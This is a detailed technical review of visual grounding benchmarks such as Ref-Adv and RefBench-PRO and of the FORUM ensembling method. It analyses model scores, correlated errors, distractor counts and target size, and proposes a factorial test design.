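| GPT-4o (numbered regions) | 52.3 | 63.7 | 38.4 |
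| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (numbered regions) | 40.8 | 45.2 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 59.4 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 59.1 | 32.6 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 54.6 | 58.4 | 47.9 |
| InternVL-3-7B | 49.5 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.1 | 58.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 49.1 | 38.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.4 | 56.9 | 46.6 |

GPT-4o may have ranked first partly because it helped build the dataset. It wrote about four-fifths of the expressions from images with numbered objects, and it was tested on images with numbered objects too. Mao and colleagues found in 2015 that their model did better on its own sentences than on human ones, and GPT-4o may have a similar advantage. Comparing its scores on human-written and model-written expressions would show whether it does.

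The answer format also affects the ranking. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, GPT-4o falls more than 9 points behind Qwen2.5-VL-72B, because its box is only as accurate as the region the segmentation program supplied. The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude is also doubtful. With step-by-step reasoning, 31% of GPT-4o's boxes that pass the 0.5 threshold also pass 0.9, but only 5% of Claude's do. If both models chose among the same regions, their boxes around correctly chosen objects should be about equally tight. Something besides their understanding of the expressions therefore probably differed between the two runs.

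No Ref-Adv scores appear to be available for closed models newer than Gemini 2.5, and the public can test models on only a subset of the benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, in which Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and other models on MIMO-Bench. MIMO-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about one object in a crowded scene, such as the defect on a particular bottle. On average, 47.7 other objects of the same category surround the target, and the best score on real photographs was about 52.8%. Newer closed models still had trouble with such scenes, but their scores for answering questions cannot be converted into scores for locating objects.

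### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Prompting the models to reason raised Acc@0.5 for 10 of the 12 on the full dataset, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of 4.4 points. GPT-4o gained the most, at 11.4 points, while the two 7-billion-parameter models did not benefit. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to the reasoning that Ref-Adv requires, and note that such prompts help little on the RefCOCO datasets and can even do harm. In their examples of failure, a model often starts with sensible checks but then misreads the image or the expression and picks the hard distractor.

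The public subset, Ref-Adv-s, has 1,142 items and comes with scores for newer open models. Some of these models have both an "Instruct" version, which can reason if prompted, and a "Thinking" version, which its developers trained to reason before answering.

| Qwen3-VL size | Instruct, direct | Instruct, prompted to reason | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.5 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| 4B | 41.9 | 42.5 | 57.6 |
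| 8B | 47.2 | 52.3 | 59.5 |
| 32B | 53.4 | 59.0 | 65.6 |
| 235B | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.1 |

The 4-billion-parameter Thinking model does as well as the 235-billion-parameter Instruct model when the Instruct model answers directly. A prompt alone adds 0.6 to 5.6 points to the models in the table, so most of the small Thinking models' advantage comes from their training. That training may have improved other abilities as well as reasoning, and the scores can't separate these effects.

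### Scores on the public subset

The highest single-model score on the subset is 68.0%, from Qwen3.5-397B. Size makes little difference within that family, since the 27-billion-parameter version scores 67.3% and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Sato and colleagues later ran other open models on the same items. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 65.1%, Gemma-4-31B 64.7% and GLM-4.6V 60.0%. Their run of Qwen3.5-27B scored only 64.3%, 3 points below the published figure for the same model and items. Gaps of this size between models may come from prompts and settings.

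A small detector for phones, presented in *Ref-YOLO-World* (Aoki, Bekku and colleagues, 2026), is at the other end of the scale. It scores 81.3% on the RefCOCOg validation set but 23.6% on the subset. Qwen3-VL-2B similarly scores 84.7% and 23.5%. A system that identified the target's category and then picked at random among the objects in that category would score between 19% and 27% on the subset, depending on the number of objects in each photograph. Both systems therefore do about as well as if they used only the category. This is some of the best evidence that a score above 80% on RefCOCOg is a poor measure of the ability to tell similar objects apart.

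However, the subset differs from the full dataset in more than size. The table gives Acc@0.5 for the three models that Dong and colleagues tested on both.

| Model | Full dataset, direct | Subset, direct | Full dataset, step by step | Subset, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.7 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.1 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

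The 7B model scores 10 points lower on the subset than on the full dataset. If the subset were a random sample, the difference would usually be within 3 points. Reasoning raises the 72B model's score by 4.2 points on the full dataset but lowers it by 1.6 on the subset. Negation appears in 40% of the subset's expressions, compared with 21% in the full dataset, but this is unlikely to explain the lower scores, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better on negated items. Differences in prompts or scoring may also have contributed. Qwen3.5-397B's 68.0% on the subset therefore can't be compared with GPT-4o's 63.7% on the full dataset to tell which model is better.

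### How much the number of distractors matters

Dong and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of distractors grows. On the subset, Qwen3.5-397B finds 70.1% of targets with two or three distractors, 67.9% with four to six, and 56.6% with seven or more. The groups contain 698, 315 and 129 items. The gap between the least and most crowded groups is 13.5 points, and its standard error is

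√(0.701 × 0.299/698 + 0.566 × 0.434/129) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. The gap is almost three standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but its size is uncertain. A 95% interval runs from about 4 to 23 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 129 crowded items. Between the first two groups, the difference of 2.2 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.1.

The other three Qwen3.5 models have gaps of 11 to 16 points, but they add little independent support because they were tested on the same 129 items. If those items are unusually hard for another reason, every model's score will be lower.

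Guessing may also account for part of the gap. Suppose that a model either understands an item or picks at random among all objects of the category. A random pick succeeds 25% to 33% of the time with two or three distractors, and at most 12.5% of the time with seven or more. Qwen3.5-397B would then understand 55% to 60% of the items in the least crowded group and 50% to 57% in the most crowded one, so the difference could be as large as 10 points or disappear. But if the model usually narrows the choice to the target and one hard distractor, a guess succeeds half the time in both groups, and the loss of understanding would be larger than the 13.5-point gap in accuracy. The models tend to choose the hard distractor, which suggests that this second assumption is at least sometimes right.

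Other results make it less likely that the number of distractors strongly affects accuracy. On the full dataset, no model scores more than 3.8 points below its overall average when there are seven or more distractors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B with reasoning scores 2.7 points below its average in these cases on the full dataset, but 13.6 points below on the subset. Sato and colleagues averaged Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and found 50.9% with two or three distractors, 54.5% with four to six and 54.3% with seven or more.

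### Other differences from the RefCOCO datasets

Dong and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that models rely on shortcuts in the older datasets and have gaps in visual reasoning. However, their statistics for the validation and test sets show that many other things changed at the same time. Object size is the square root of an object's area, in pixels.

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
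|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of distractors | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.64 | 4.01 |
| Mean length in words | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| Expressions with negation | 0.99% | 3.36% | 1.41% | 21.25% |
| Range of object sizes | 105–607 | 105–607 | 83–610 | 30–607 |
| Source of photographs | COCO | COCO | COCO | COCO and OpenImages |

RefCOCO and Ref-Adv have almost the same average number of distractors, so the average cannot explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 92.7% on RefCOCO and 58.3% on Ref-Adv. The distributions do differ, as many items in the older datasets have a single distractor, while every Ref-Adv item has at least two. But the gap is wide even in the photographs with the fewest distractors. Qwen3-VL-235B averages about 90% on the RefCOCO datasets, but its Instruct and Thinking versions score 63.3% and 69.6% on Ref-Adv-s items with two or three distractors.

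The similarity of the distractors is a better candidate than their number, and Ref-Adv was designed to change that similarity. However, the figure of 4.01 counts every other object of the target's category. Mundra and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a count of hard distractors. Dong and colleagues do not report how many hard distractors RefCOCO has, so the table does not show how much the similarity changed.

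Smaller objects could lower the scores even if models understood every expression, since small boxes leave less room for error at the same IoU threshold. The table gives the range of sizes but not the number of small targets, so the effect of size is unknown. Longer expressions can be misunderstood in more ways, but Dong and colleagues found that accuracy on the older datasets can rise with length, because a long description of an object with few distractors gives the model several ways to find it.

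The photographs in Ref-Adv may also be less familiar to the models, because many models were trained on the training splits of the RefCOCO datasets and Ref-Adv has a larger share of rare object categories. The higher scores with "the one" on the older datasets fit this explanation, but they could also arise because people tend to describe prominent objects.

Researchers can already separate some of these factors using public data. Dong and colleagues' repository contains every Qwen prediction on the subset, along with the true box, the number of distractors, the source of the photograph, and whether the expression uses negation or was written by a person. Anyone could use these records to compare results for small and large targets, or for COCO and OpenImages photographs. They could also identify cases where the model chose the right object but drew the box too inaccurately to meet the overlap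 threshold.

Isolating the effect of the distractors requires changing them while keeping the target, the expression and the rest of the photograph the same. Mundra and colleagues did something close to this in MIMO-Bench by greying out or painting over distractors in the same image, which made models more accurate. When a mark on the target replaced the referring expression, accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average. Finding the right object was therefore a substantial part of the difficulty, even though the task was to answer a question about it.

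*ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the steps of the search. It divides a complex request into an ordered series of smaller ones and checks the boxes after each. For the mugs, a model would first have to mark both mugs on the tray and then only the full one. An error at the first step would mean that it had missed the group difference, and an error at the second that it had missed the difference within the pair. Ref-Adv scores only the final box, so its score doesn't distinguish between these errors. More than 20 models had difficulty getting a whole *ReferFlow* series right. However, *ReferFlow* supplies the steps, so the model doesn't have to divide up the expression itself.

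### Human accuracy

Dong and colleagues report human success rates on the Ref-Adv project page but not in the paper. On a randomly selected part of the benchmark, the rates were 90.3% for "Human Expert (High)" and 80.6% for "Human Expert (Medium)". The page does not explain these labels or give the number of items. With 100 items, for example, the standard errors would be about 3 and 4 percentage points.

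Qwen3.5-397B scores 68.0%, which is 22 points below the higher human figure and 13 below the lower one. The lower figure comes from an expert who missed almost one in five items, even though three annotators had approved every item as correct and unambiguous. Some of those misses may come from carelessness or loosely drawn boxes, and others from expressions that seemed clear only to people who had already seen the answer.

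People fail on 10% to 19% of the items and the model fails on 32%, so the model should not be judged against a perfect score. Dong and colleagues also give no human score for the RefCOCO datasets under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the drop of more than 30 points for models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B arises because the items are harder for everyone.

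## FORUM: whether different models choose the same wrong object

Qwen3.5-397B misses 32% of the targets in the public subset of Ref-Adv (2026). Models that fail on different targets can correct each other, but if they pick the same wrong objects, the cause probably lies in the scenes, the labels or something the models have in common. Sato and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with FORUM, which combines the boxes of several models without retraining them.

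### From three boxes to one

FORUM has four steps:

1. Three models each draw a box for the same photograph and expression.
2. A program links any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and linked boxes form a group.
3. The group with boxes from the most models wins.
4. The program returns the medoid, which is the box in the winning group that overlaps the others most, measured by the sum of its IoUs with them.

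Suppose the target is a mug whose box is 100 pixels wide. Three models draw boxes that match its top, bottom and left edges but extend too far right, with widths of 105, 110 and 160 pixels. Even the narrowest and widest of these have an IoU of 105/160, or 0.66, so all three form one group.

| Width of box | Sum of IoUs with the other two boxes | IoU with the mug's true box |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
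| 110 | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| 160 | 1.34 | 0.63 |

FORUM returns the medoid, here the 110-pixel box, which passes even the 0.9 threshold. Averaging the three boxes would give a width of 125 pixels and an IoU of 0.80, which fails at 0.9. The medoid is not always the best box, but one loose box cannot widen it as it would the average.

If the third model had drawn its box around a different mug, the other two would have outvoted it. Two boxes always overlap each other equally, so the medoid rule produces a tie, and FORUM returns the box from whichever model comes first in a fixed order. It does the same if all three models choose different mugs.

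Sato and colleagues tested two main trios of models. The Qwen3.6 trio consists of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B, and Qwen3.6 is by far the strongest. The Qwen3.5 trio consists of Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which are about equally good. In this trio, Gemma and GLM usually contribute a second box from a zoomed-in view.

### How often two models fail together

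Among eight models, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.47 if they came from different families and 0.63 if they came from the same family. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's failure doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that both fail on exactly the same items.

Sato and colleagues call the errors of different families weakly correlated, but 0.47 is a substantial correlation. If two models each fail with probability e and r is the correlation between their right-or-wrong scores, then

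P(both fail) = e² + r e(1 − e)

The three Qwen3.5 models each fail on about 37% of items at an IoU of 0.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.47. Two of them would therefore fail together on 25% of items, compared with 14% if their errors were independent. When one failed, the other would fail 67% of the time, or 77% if the correlation were 0.63.

The difference between 0.47 and 0.63 still matters for combining models. In a controlled comparison, Sato and colleagues used one box per model and measured mean accuracy, the average of Acc@0.5, Acc@0.75 and Acc@0.9. The Qwen3.5 trio scored 54.6, 5.4 points above the average of its members. Three Qwen models scored 52.5, only 2.5 points above their own average, although they were slightly better individually. Three answers from Qwen3.5-27B alone scored 50.4.

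These correlations measure how often two models both fail, but the models may still choose different wrong objects. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often they give the same wrong answer, as a fraction of the cases in which at least one is wrong. For boxes, two wrong answers could count as the same if their IoU is at least 0.5. Sato and colleagues do not report such a measure, but their results on agreement allow a rough estimate of how often all three models make the same mistake.

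### Agreement as a sign of correctness

With the Qwen3.5 trio, accuracy was 31% when only one model chose a box, 60% when two agreed and 85% when all three did. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of correctness that needs no labels.

Agreement is far from a guarantee that the answer is correct, though. The published counts imply that all three models agreed on about 520 items. If 15% of those answers were wrong, all three models drew overlapping but wrong boxes on nearly 80 items. Random choice would probably produce fewer. If all three models failed on about 250 items, as the Qwen3.6 trio does, and each picked at random between two distractors, they would all pick the same one about 60 times. Many photographs have more than two distractors, which would make such matches rarer. The models therefore seem to favour the same wrong objects, which fits the observation by Dong and colleagues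 that models often choose the hard distractor. However, some of the 80 cases may be loose boxes around the right object, or correct answers to items with a wrong label.

Consistent answers from a single model may also be a sign of correctness. Sato and colleagues sampled eight more answers from Qwen3.5-27B for each item and called the model confident if at least seven supported the same choice. The table gives the accuracy of its original answers.

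| | At least two models agree | Fewer than two models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 85.0% of 579 items | 33.3% of 39 items |
| Not confident | 55.8% of 360 items | 29.3% of 92 items |

When the model was confident but the others disagreed, it was right on 13 of 39 items. With so few items, the 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 48%, but even its upper end is far below 85%. In these cases, comparing models reveals errors that asking the same model again would miss.

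The table implies that Qwen3.5-27B was confident and wrong on about 113 items, and at least two models agreed on 87 of them. A warning triggered by disagreement would have caught only about 26 of these errors. Sato and colleagues also calculated that agreement provides 0.12 bits of information about whether an answer is correct, and confidence provides 0.10 bits. Removing all uncertainty would take about 0.9 bits, so each leaves most of it unresolved.

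In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 text-only models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this also holds for vision-language models, agreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

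A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Gains in accuracy and their cost

FORUM beats its best member on the public subset of Ref-Adv. "Averaging" in the table uses the same groups of boxes as FORUM but returns their average instead of the medoid.

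| System | Mean accuracy | Acc@0.5 | Acc@0.75 | Acc@0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 21.5 | 51.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.4 | 64.7 | 53.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.2 | 65.1 | 55.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, published scores | 52.6 | 68.0 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| Averaging, Qwen3.6 trio | 48.2 | 70.2 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| FORUM, Qwen3.6 trio | 55.4 | 69.8 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| FORUM, Qwen3.5 trio | 55.3 | 69.1 | 59.5 | 37.2 |

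The Qwen3.6 trio beats its best member by 3.2 points in mean accuracy, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 4.5. It beats the best published single model, Qwen3.5-397B, by 2.8 points. When Sato and colleagues ran that model themselves, it scored 53.7, which reduces the lead to 1.7 points.

Most of FORUM's improvement over Qwen3.6 comes from finding the right object rather than from outlining it better, since Acc@0.5 rises by 4.7 points and Acc@0.9 by only 0.9. Plain averaging does slightly better than FORUM at the 0.5 threshold but much worse at 0.9, because Nemotron's loose boxes distort the average. Taking the median of each coordinate also avoids this problem, and its mean accuracy is slightly higher than the medoid's for both trios (55.5 and 55.7). The gain therefore doesn't depend on returning a box that one of the models drew.

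The benefit also extends to ordinary photographs. On RefCOCO+ testB, the Qwen3.6 trio reaches an Acc@0.5 of 81.5, compared with 79.3 for Qwen3.6 alone.

The Qwen3.6 trio needs three model calls per answer and about 1.5 times as much computation per item as Qwen3.5-397B, but unlike Qwen3.5-397B, it can run on a single GPU. Gao and colleagues report an Acc@0.5 of 67.7 on Ref-Adv for their own single model, about 2 points below the trio.

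### Items that defeat all three models

The Qwen3.6 trio fails on about 30% of items at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In 28% of these failures, at least one model had found the target, but FORUM returned another box. In the other 72%, no model had found it, so choosing a different model's box could not have helped. This second group makes up about 22% of all items, or some 250 of the 1,142, so even a perfect method of choosing would reach only 78.2% accuracy.

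If the three models failed independently, they would all fail on

0.349 × 0.353 × 0.485 ≈ 0.06

or 6% of items. The actual share is more than three times as high. Hard scenes, shared weaknesses and faulty labels could all cause this overlap, and an error correlation does not distinguish between them.

Human scores help estimate how much of the 22% that all three models missed is due to the models. The better of Dong and colleagues' two human experts scored 90.3%. Even if all of this expert's errors were among the 22%, the expert would still have solved the rest of those items, which make up about 12% of the full set. For the other expert, who scored 80.6%, the same calculation guarantees only about 2%. Shared weaknesses therefore probably explain part of the 22%, but the estimate depends heavily on which expert is the standard.

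Results on the older datasets suggest how much faulty labels can affect scores. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* reports faults in 14% of the items in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. Removing these items raised the tested models' scores by only 1.6 to 3.1 points. CogVLM's score on RefCOCO+, for example, rose from 88.55 to 91.43, which implies that it had succeeded on about 80% of the faulty items. It could do so because the faults include typos and other flaws that don't necessarily hide the target.

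The faulty items that CogVLM failed make up about 5% of RefCOCO+ and less of the other two datasets. If a similar share of Ref-Adv were faulty, that would explain less than a quarter of the items that all three Qwen3.6 models fail. Ref-Adv's labels may be better, because three annotators approved each item. But its expressions depend on small differences between similar objects, so a single wrong detail is more likely to make an expression describe the wrong object.

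Showing the roughly 250 items to new people would separate the explanations better. They should see each photograph and expression without the labelled box, and the items should be mixed with ones the models solved so that people do not expect a trick. If most people choose the labelled target, the models share a weakness. If most choose another object, the label is probably wrong, especially if the models chose that object too. If people disagree, the expression is ambiguous or the scene is hard for everyone.

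*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a comparable check of 15 text-only models on estimation questions. The models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the shared errors. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an audit for the Ref-Adv items that several models get wrong.

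Models that fail in the same way may do so for different reasons. In MIMO-Bench, the test with crowded scenes, Mundra and colleagues found that some models improved more when a mark on the target replaced the referring expression, while others improved more when fewer distractors were visible. Qwen3-30B-A3B was in the first group and Qwen3-32B in the second, although both belong to the same model family.

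### Negation and the number of distractors

Neither negation nor a large number of distractors predicts well where Qwen3.6 fails on Ref-Adv, though both are common explanations for why its items are hard. The table gives mean accuracy.

| Items | Number | Qwen3.6 | FORUM, Qwen3.6 trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 457 | 57.5 | 61.2 |
| Without negation | 685 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| 2–3 distractors | 698 | 50.9 | 55.2 |
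| 4–6 distractors | 315 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| 7 or more distractors | 129 | 54.3 | 54.5 |

Qwen3.6 scores 8.8 points higher on expressions with negation, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that overlooked the word "not" should do badly on these items, because many of them negate a feature of the hard distractor. If it read "the mug on the tray that is not empty" as a request for the empty mug, it would choose the distractor. Qwen3.6 evidently avoids this mistake most of the time.

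This result does not show that negation makes an expression easier. The two groups contain different photographs, and the negated items may have larger targets or more obvious differences between the objects. Larger targets would raise this score in particular, because two of its three thresholds require an accurate box. A fair comparison would describe the same target twice, once as "the full mug" and once as "the mug that is not empty". GPT-4o's candidate expressions may already include some suitable pairs.

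The results for distractors are less certain. Qwen3.6 scores 3.4 points higher with seven or more distractors than with two or three, but the standard error is about 4 points, so the data are also compatible with a small fall.

They still contrast with the results for the Qwen3.5 models, whose Acc@0.5 drops by 11 to 16 points on the same items. The difference in metric alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. If Qwen3.6's Acc@0.5 in the most crowded group were 56.6%, the same as Qwen3.5-397B's, a mean accuracy of 54.3 would require at least 88% of the boxes that passed the 0.5 threshold to pass 0.9 as well. Over the whole subset, only 56% of Qwen3.6's boxes that pass 0.5 also pass 0.9. Its Acc@0.5 in crowded photographs is therefore probably higher than 56.6%, either because the model is less affected by crowding or because Sato and colleagues ran it with different prompts and settings.

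FORUM's advantage over Qwen3.6 also shrinks as the number of distractors rises, from 4.3 points to 1.8 and then 0.2. Crowding may therefore hurt Gemma and Nemotron more than Qwen3.6, which would make their votes less useful. This is uncertain because the most crowded group has only 129 items. The number of distractors is at best a rough guide to difficulty, because its effect seems to depend on both the model and the scene.

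## RefBench-PRO and COOCO: crowding, small targets and out-of-place objects

A photograph with many distractors usually has smaller objects too, and a speaker may have to identify the target by mentioning other objects, as in "the mug beside the laptop that stands under the lamp". Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *RefBench-PRO* how far accuracy falls with each of these three difficulties. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) study a fourth in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, an object that does not suit its surroundings, such as a large piece of ham on an office desk.

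### How RefBench-PRO makes its items

RefBench-PRO has 6,000 expressions for 3,102 photographs, with 1,000 expressions for each of six tasks. Models did most of the work of making them:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lists the objects in a photograph, with the category, attributes, relations and a short description of each.
2. The detector Grounding DINO draws a box for each description. Photographs with fewer than five objects drop out.
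3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares each box with the listed properties, and only objects that match on every property remain.
4. Fixed rules assign each object to a task, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes an expression for it.
5. Two checks remove expressions that do not fit the box or that also fit something else.

Ten annotators then corrected the items that went into the benchmark. The examples in this table are invented.

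| Task | What singles out the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A visible property that no other object of its category has | "the chipped mug" |
| Position | Its place relative to objects of other categories | "the mug behind the laptop" |
| Interaction | Its place among three or more objects of its own category | "the second mug from the left" |
| Relation | A comparison with another object | "the mug that is the same colour as the lamp" |
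| Commonsense | Its purpose | "something to drink coffee from" |
| Reject | Nothing, because no object fits | "the green mug", when every mug is blue |

Attribute, Position and Interaction count as perception tasks, and the rest as reasoning tasks. The prompt for Position requires a phrase that, without its spatial clue, would fit at least one other object, so these items should contain a hard distractor.

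Grounding DINO also had to be able to detect every target from a plain description. This requirement excluded objects that were too small or too well hidden for the detector, so the measured effect of size is probably smaller than it would be in a random sample of objects.

### Scores on the six tasks

Gao and colleagues tested 24 models: two detectors, three closed models, seven models specialised in locating objects and 12 general open models. The *RefBench-PRO* project page later added Qwen3-VL-32B. None of these models was released after October 2025.

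For tasks with a target, the score is the average accuracy at nine IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. For Reject, a model succeeds if it draws no box or states that the object is absent. The table gives selected results in percent, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Perception tasks | Relation and Commonsense | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO L | 40.9 | 32.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.2 | 24.6 | – |
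| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.9 | 7.7 | – |
| InternVL3-78B | 29.4 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1 | 63.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3 | 68.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 4.5 |

Gao and colleagues take GPT-5's low score as a sign that strong general models are limited at this task. Some of the low scores are hard to believe, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL-3-78B, with step-by-step reasoning, found 32.6% and 47.9% of the targets in Ref-Adv (2026), even at the strict threshold of 0.75. A mismatch in coordinate format, like the one that spoiled some of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers in POVBench, could explain why these two models do so much worse here.

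Reasoning before answering helped on Relation and Commonsense, but by very different amounts. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than the Instruct version, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 7.5 to 10.9 points higher than its base model. The larger gain may come partly from the additional training that turns a base model into a finished one.

Models performed worst by far on the Reject task, where none in the original test scored above 28.5%. When Gao and colleagues instead asked five models whether the object was present, the models answered correctly 47% to 64% of the time, while guessing would be correct about half the time.

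### Three declines, probably in percentage points

Gao and colleagues divided the perception items into levels of difficulty in three ways and compared a selection of models across the levels.

| Scale | Average decline as reported |
|---|---|
| Number of distractors of the target's category | 20.77% |
| Share of the picture that the target's box covers | 25.64% |
| Number of intermediate objects named on the way to the target | 10.88% |

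The paper's text does not give the boundaries of the levels or the number of items in each. It also does not specify whether the declines are in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy.

The three declines are very probably in points, because two other percentages that Gao and colleagues report fit points much better than relative drops. They put the average drop from the perception tasks to Relation and Commonsense at 6.02%. In their results, the average gap for the 24 models is 5.75 points, or about 12% of the perception score. They also write that the detectors drop by 11% when expressions require reasoning. The two detectors lose 8.2 and 10.7 points, or 20% and 26% of their perception scores.

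A model that starts at 65% accuracy would fall to about 39% if it lost 25.64 percentage points, but to about 48% if it lost 25.64% of its accuracy.

### Why the declines do not rank the difficulties

In these results, accuracy seems to fall most with small targets and least with long chains of objects, but the size of each decline depends on how far apart the easiest and hardest levels are. Suppose each additional distractor lowers accuracy by 2 points. If the easiest level averages two distractors and the hardest seven, accuracy falls by 10 points. Redefining the hardest level to average 12 would increase the decline to 20 points, even with the same model and photographs. No number of distractors is naturally equivalent to a given reduction in target area, so there is no neutral way to set the levels.

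The scales also overlap. If ten equally large mugs stand side by side, none of them can cover more than a tenth of the picture. Imagine a model that finds 80% of large targets and 50% of small ones, however many distractors there are. If 80% of the targets are large in sparse photographs and 20% in crowded ones, its accuracy is

sparse: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%

crowded: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56%

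Accuracy falls by 18 points as the photographs become more crowded, even though the distractors do not reduce accuracy. This drop could equally be an effect of target size. Adding the three declines together would be wrong because they may all include part of the same loss.

The mix of tasks also changes with the number of distractors. An Interaction item has at least two distractors, so photographs with only one contain just Attribute and Position items. The 24 models average 45.2 on Interaction and 49.1 on the other two perception tasks, so a change in the mix alone would explain at most about 4 points of an average model's decline. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it could explain up to 9 points.

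Despite these problems, the declines show that models do considerably worse on some recognisable groups of items, but not which property of those items is responsible. The scores on Ref-Adv (2026) gave mixed evidence about the effect of the number of distractors, and RefBench-PRO's larger decline cannot resolve that question.

### Small targets and strict thresholds

Part of the decline on smaller targets may come from the scoring. Images in RefBench-PRO average about 1,600 by 1,300 pixels. A box of the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right passes all nine IoU thresholds if the target is 400 by 400 pixels, but only four if it is 50 by 50. A model could therefore find both objects and still score 100% on the large one and 44% on the small one.

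Models may make smaller errors when drawing small boxes, which would reduce this effect. Counting how often the predicted box overlaps the target more than any distractor would show how much of the decline comes from choosing the wrong object.

To improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, Gao and colleagues trained it on expressions from the same automatic procedure. Their method, Ref-R1, first trains the model to reason step by step, then rewards boxes that pass an IoU threshold. The threshold rises during training and is lower for small targets. The average score on the five tasks with a target rose from 57.6% to 69.4%, while the average on the RefCOCO datasets rose only from 86.7% to 88.8%. Some of the larger gain may come from the model learning how the procedure phrases its expressions.

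The allowance for small targets is slight. If s is the share of the picture that the target covers, the threshold at the end of training is

0.8 − 0.15 × (1 − s)

This gives 0.65 for a target that covers 1% of the picture and 0.68 for one that covers 20%. The moving threshold raised the five-task average by 1.5 points over a fixed one, but its rise during training probably accounts for more of this gain than its adjustment for size. Scores for small and large targets before and after training would show whether small ones benefited.

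### A factorial design

A tester could separate the three difficulties by varying each one independently and trying every combination. Computer-generated scenes would make this practical. For example, a scene could show a desk with two laptops, only one of them under a lamp, and a mug beside each laptop. The target is the mug beside the laptop under the lamp, and the only book on the desk is on the other side of that mug.

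| Factor | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Two other mugs on the desk | Eight other mugs on the desk |
| Target size | The scene fills the picture | The scene shrinks to a quarter of the area, on a plain background |
| Intermediate objects | "The mug beside the book" | "The mug beside the laptop that stands under the lamp" |

The second laptop makes the longer chain necessary, because "the mug beside the laptop" would fit two mugs. The extra mugs must not be near the book or the laptop under the lamp, so that both phrases still fit only the target. The longer phrase also has more words, which could itself cause errors. Padding the short phrase with harmless words would test this.

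Each factor has two versions, so every scene yields eight test items. The effect of the distractors is the average accuracy on the four items with two other mugs minus the average on the four items with eight other mugs. Both groups contain the same sizes and phrases, so neither size nor phrasing can produce the difference.

The design can also reveal combinations that are worse than the sum of their parts. Extra mugs may hardly matter when the target is large but cause many errors when it is small. The measure of this is

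(drop from extra mugs when the target is small) − (drop from extra mugs when it is large)

The effect of the combination takes more data to estimate than the overall effect of the distractors. With 250 scenes (2,000 items) and accuracy around 60%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for the overall effect and twice that for the combination, if the items were independent. Comparing versions of the same scene should reduce both standard errors.

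The results would still depend on the versions chosen, since adding eight mugs is as arbitrary as adding 12. By testing several numbers and sizes, researchers could report how much performance falls with each added mug and each halving of the target's area, which is more useful than a single decline between two levels.

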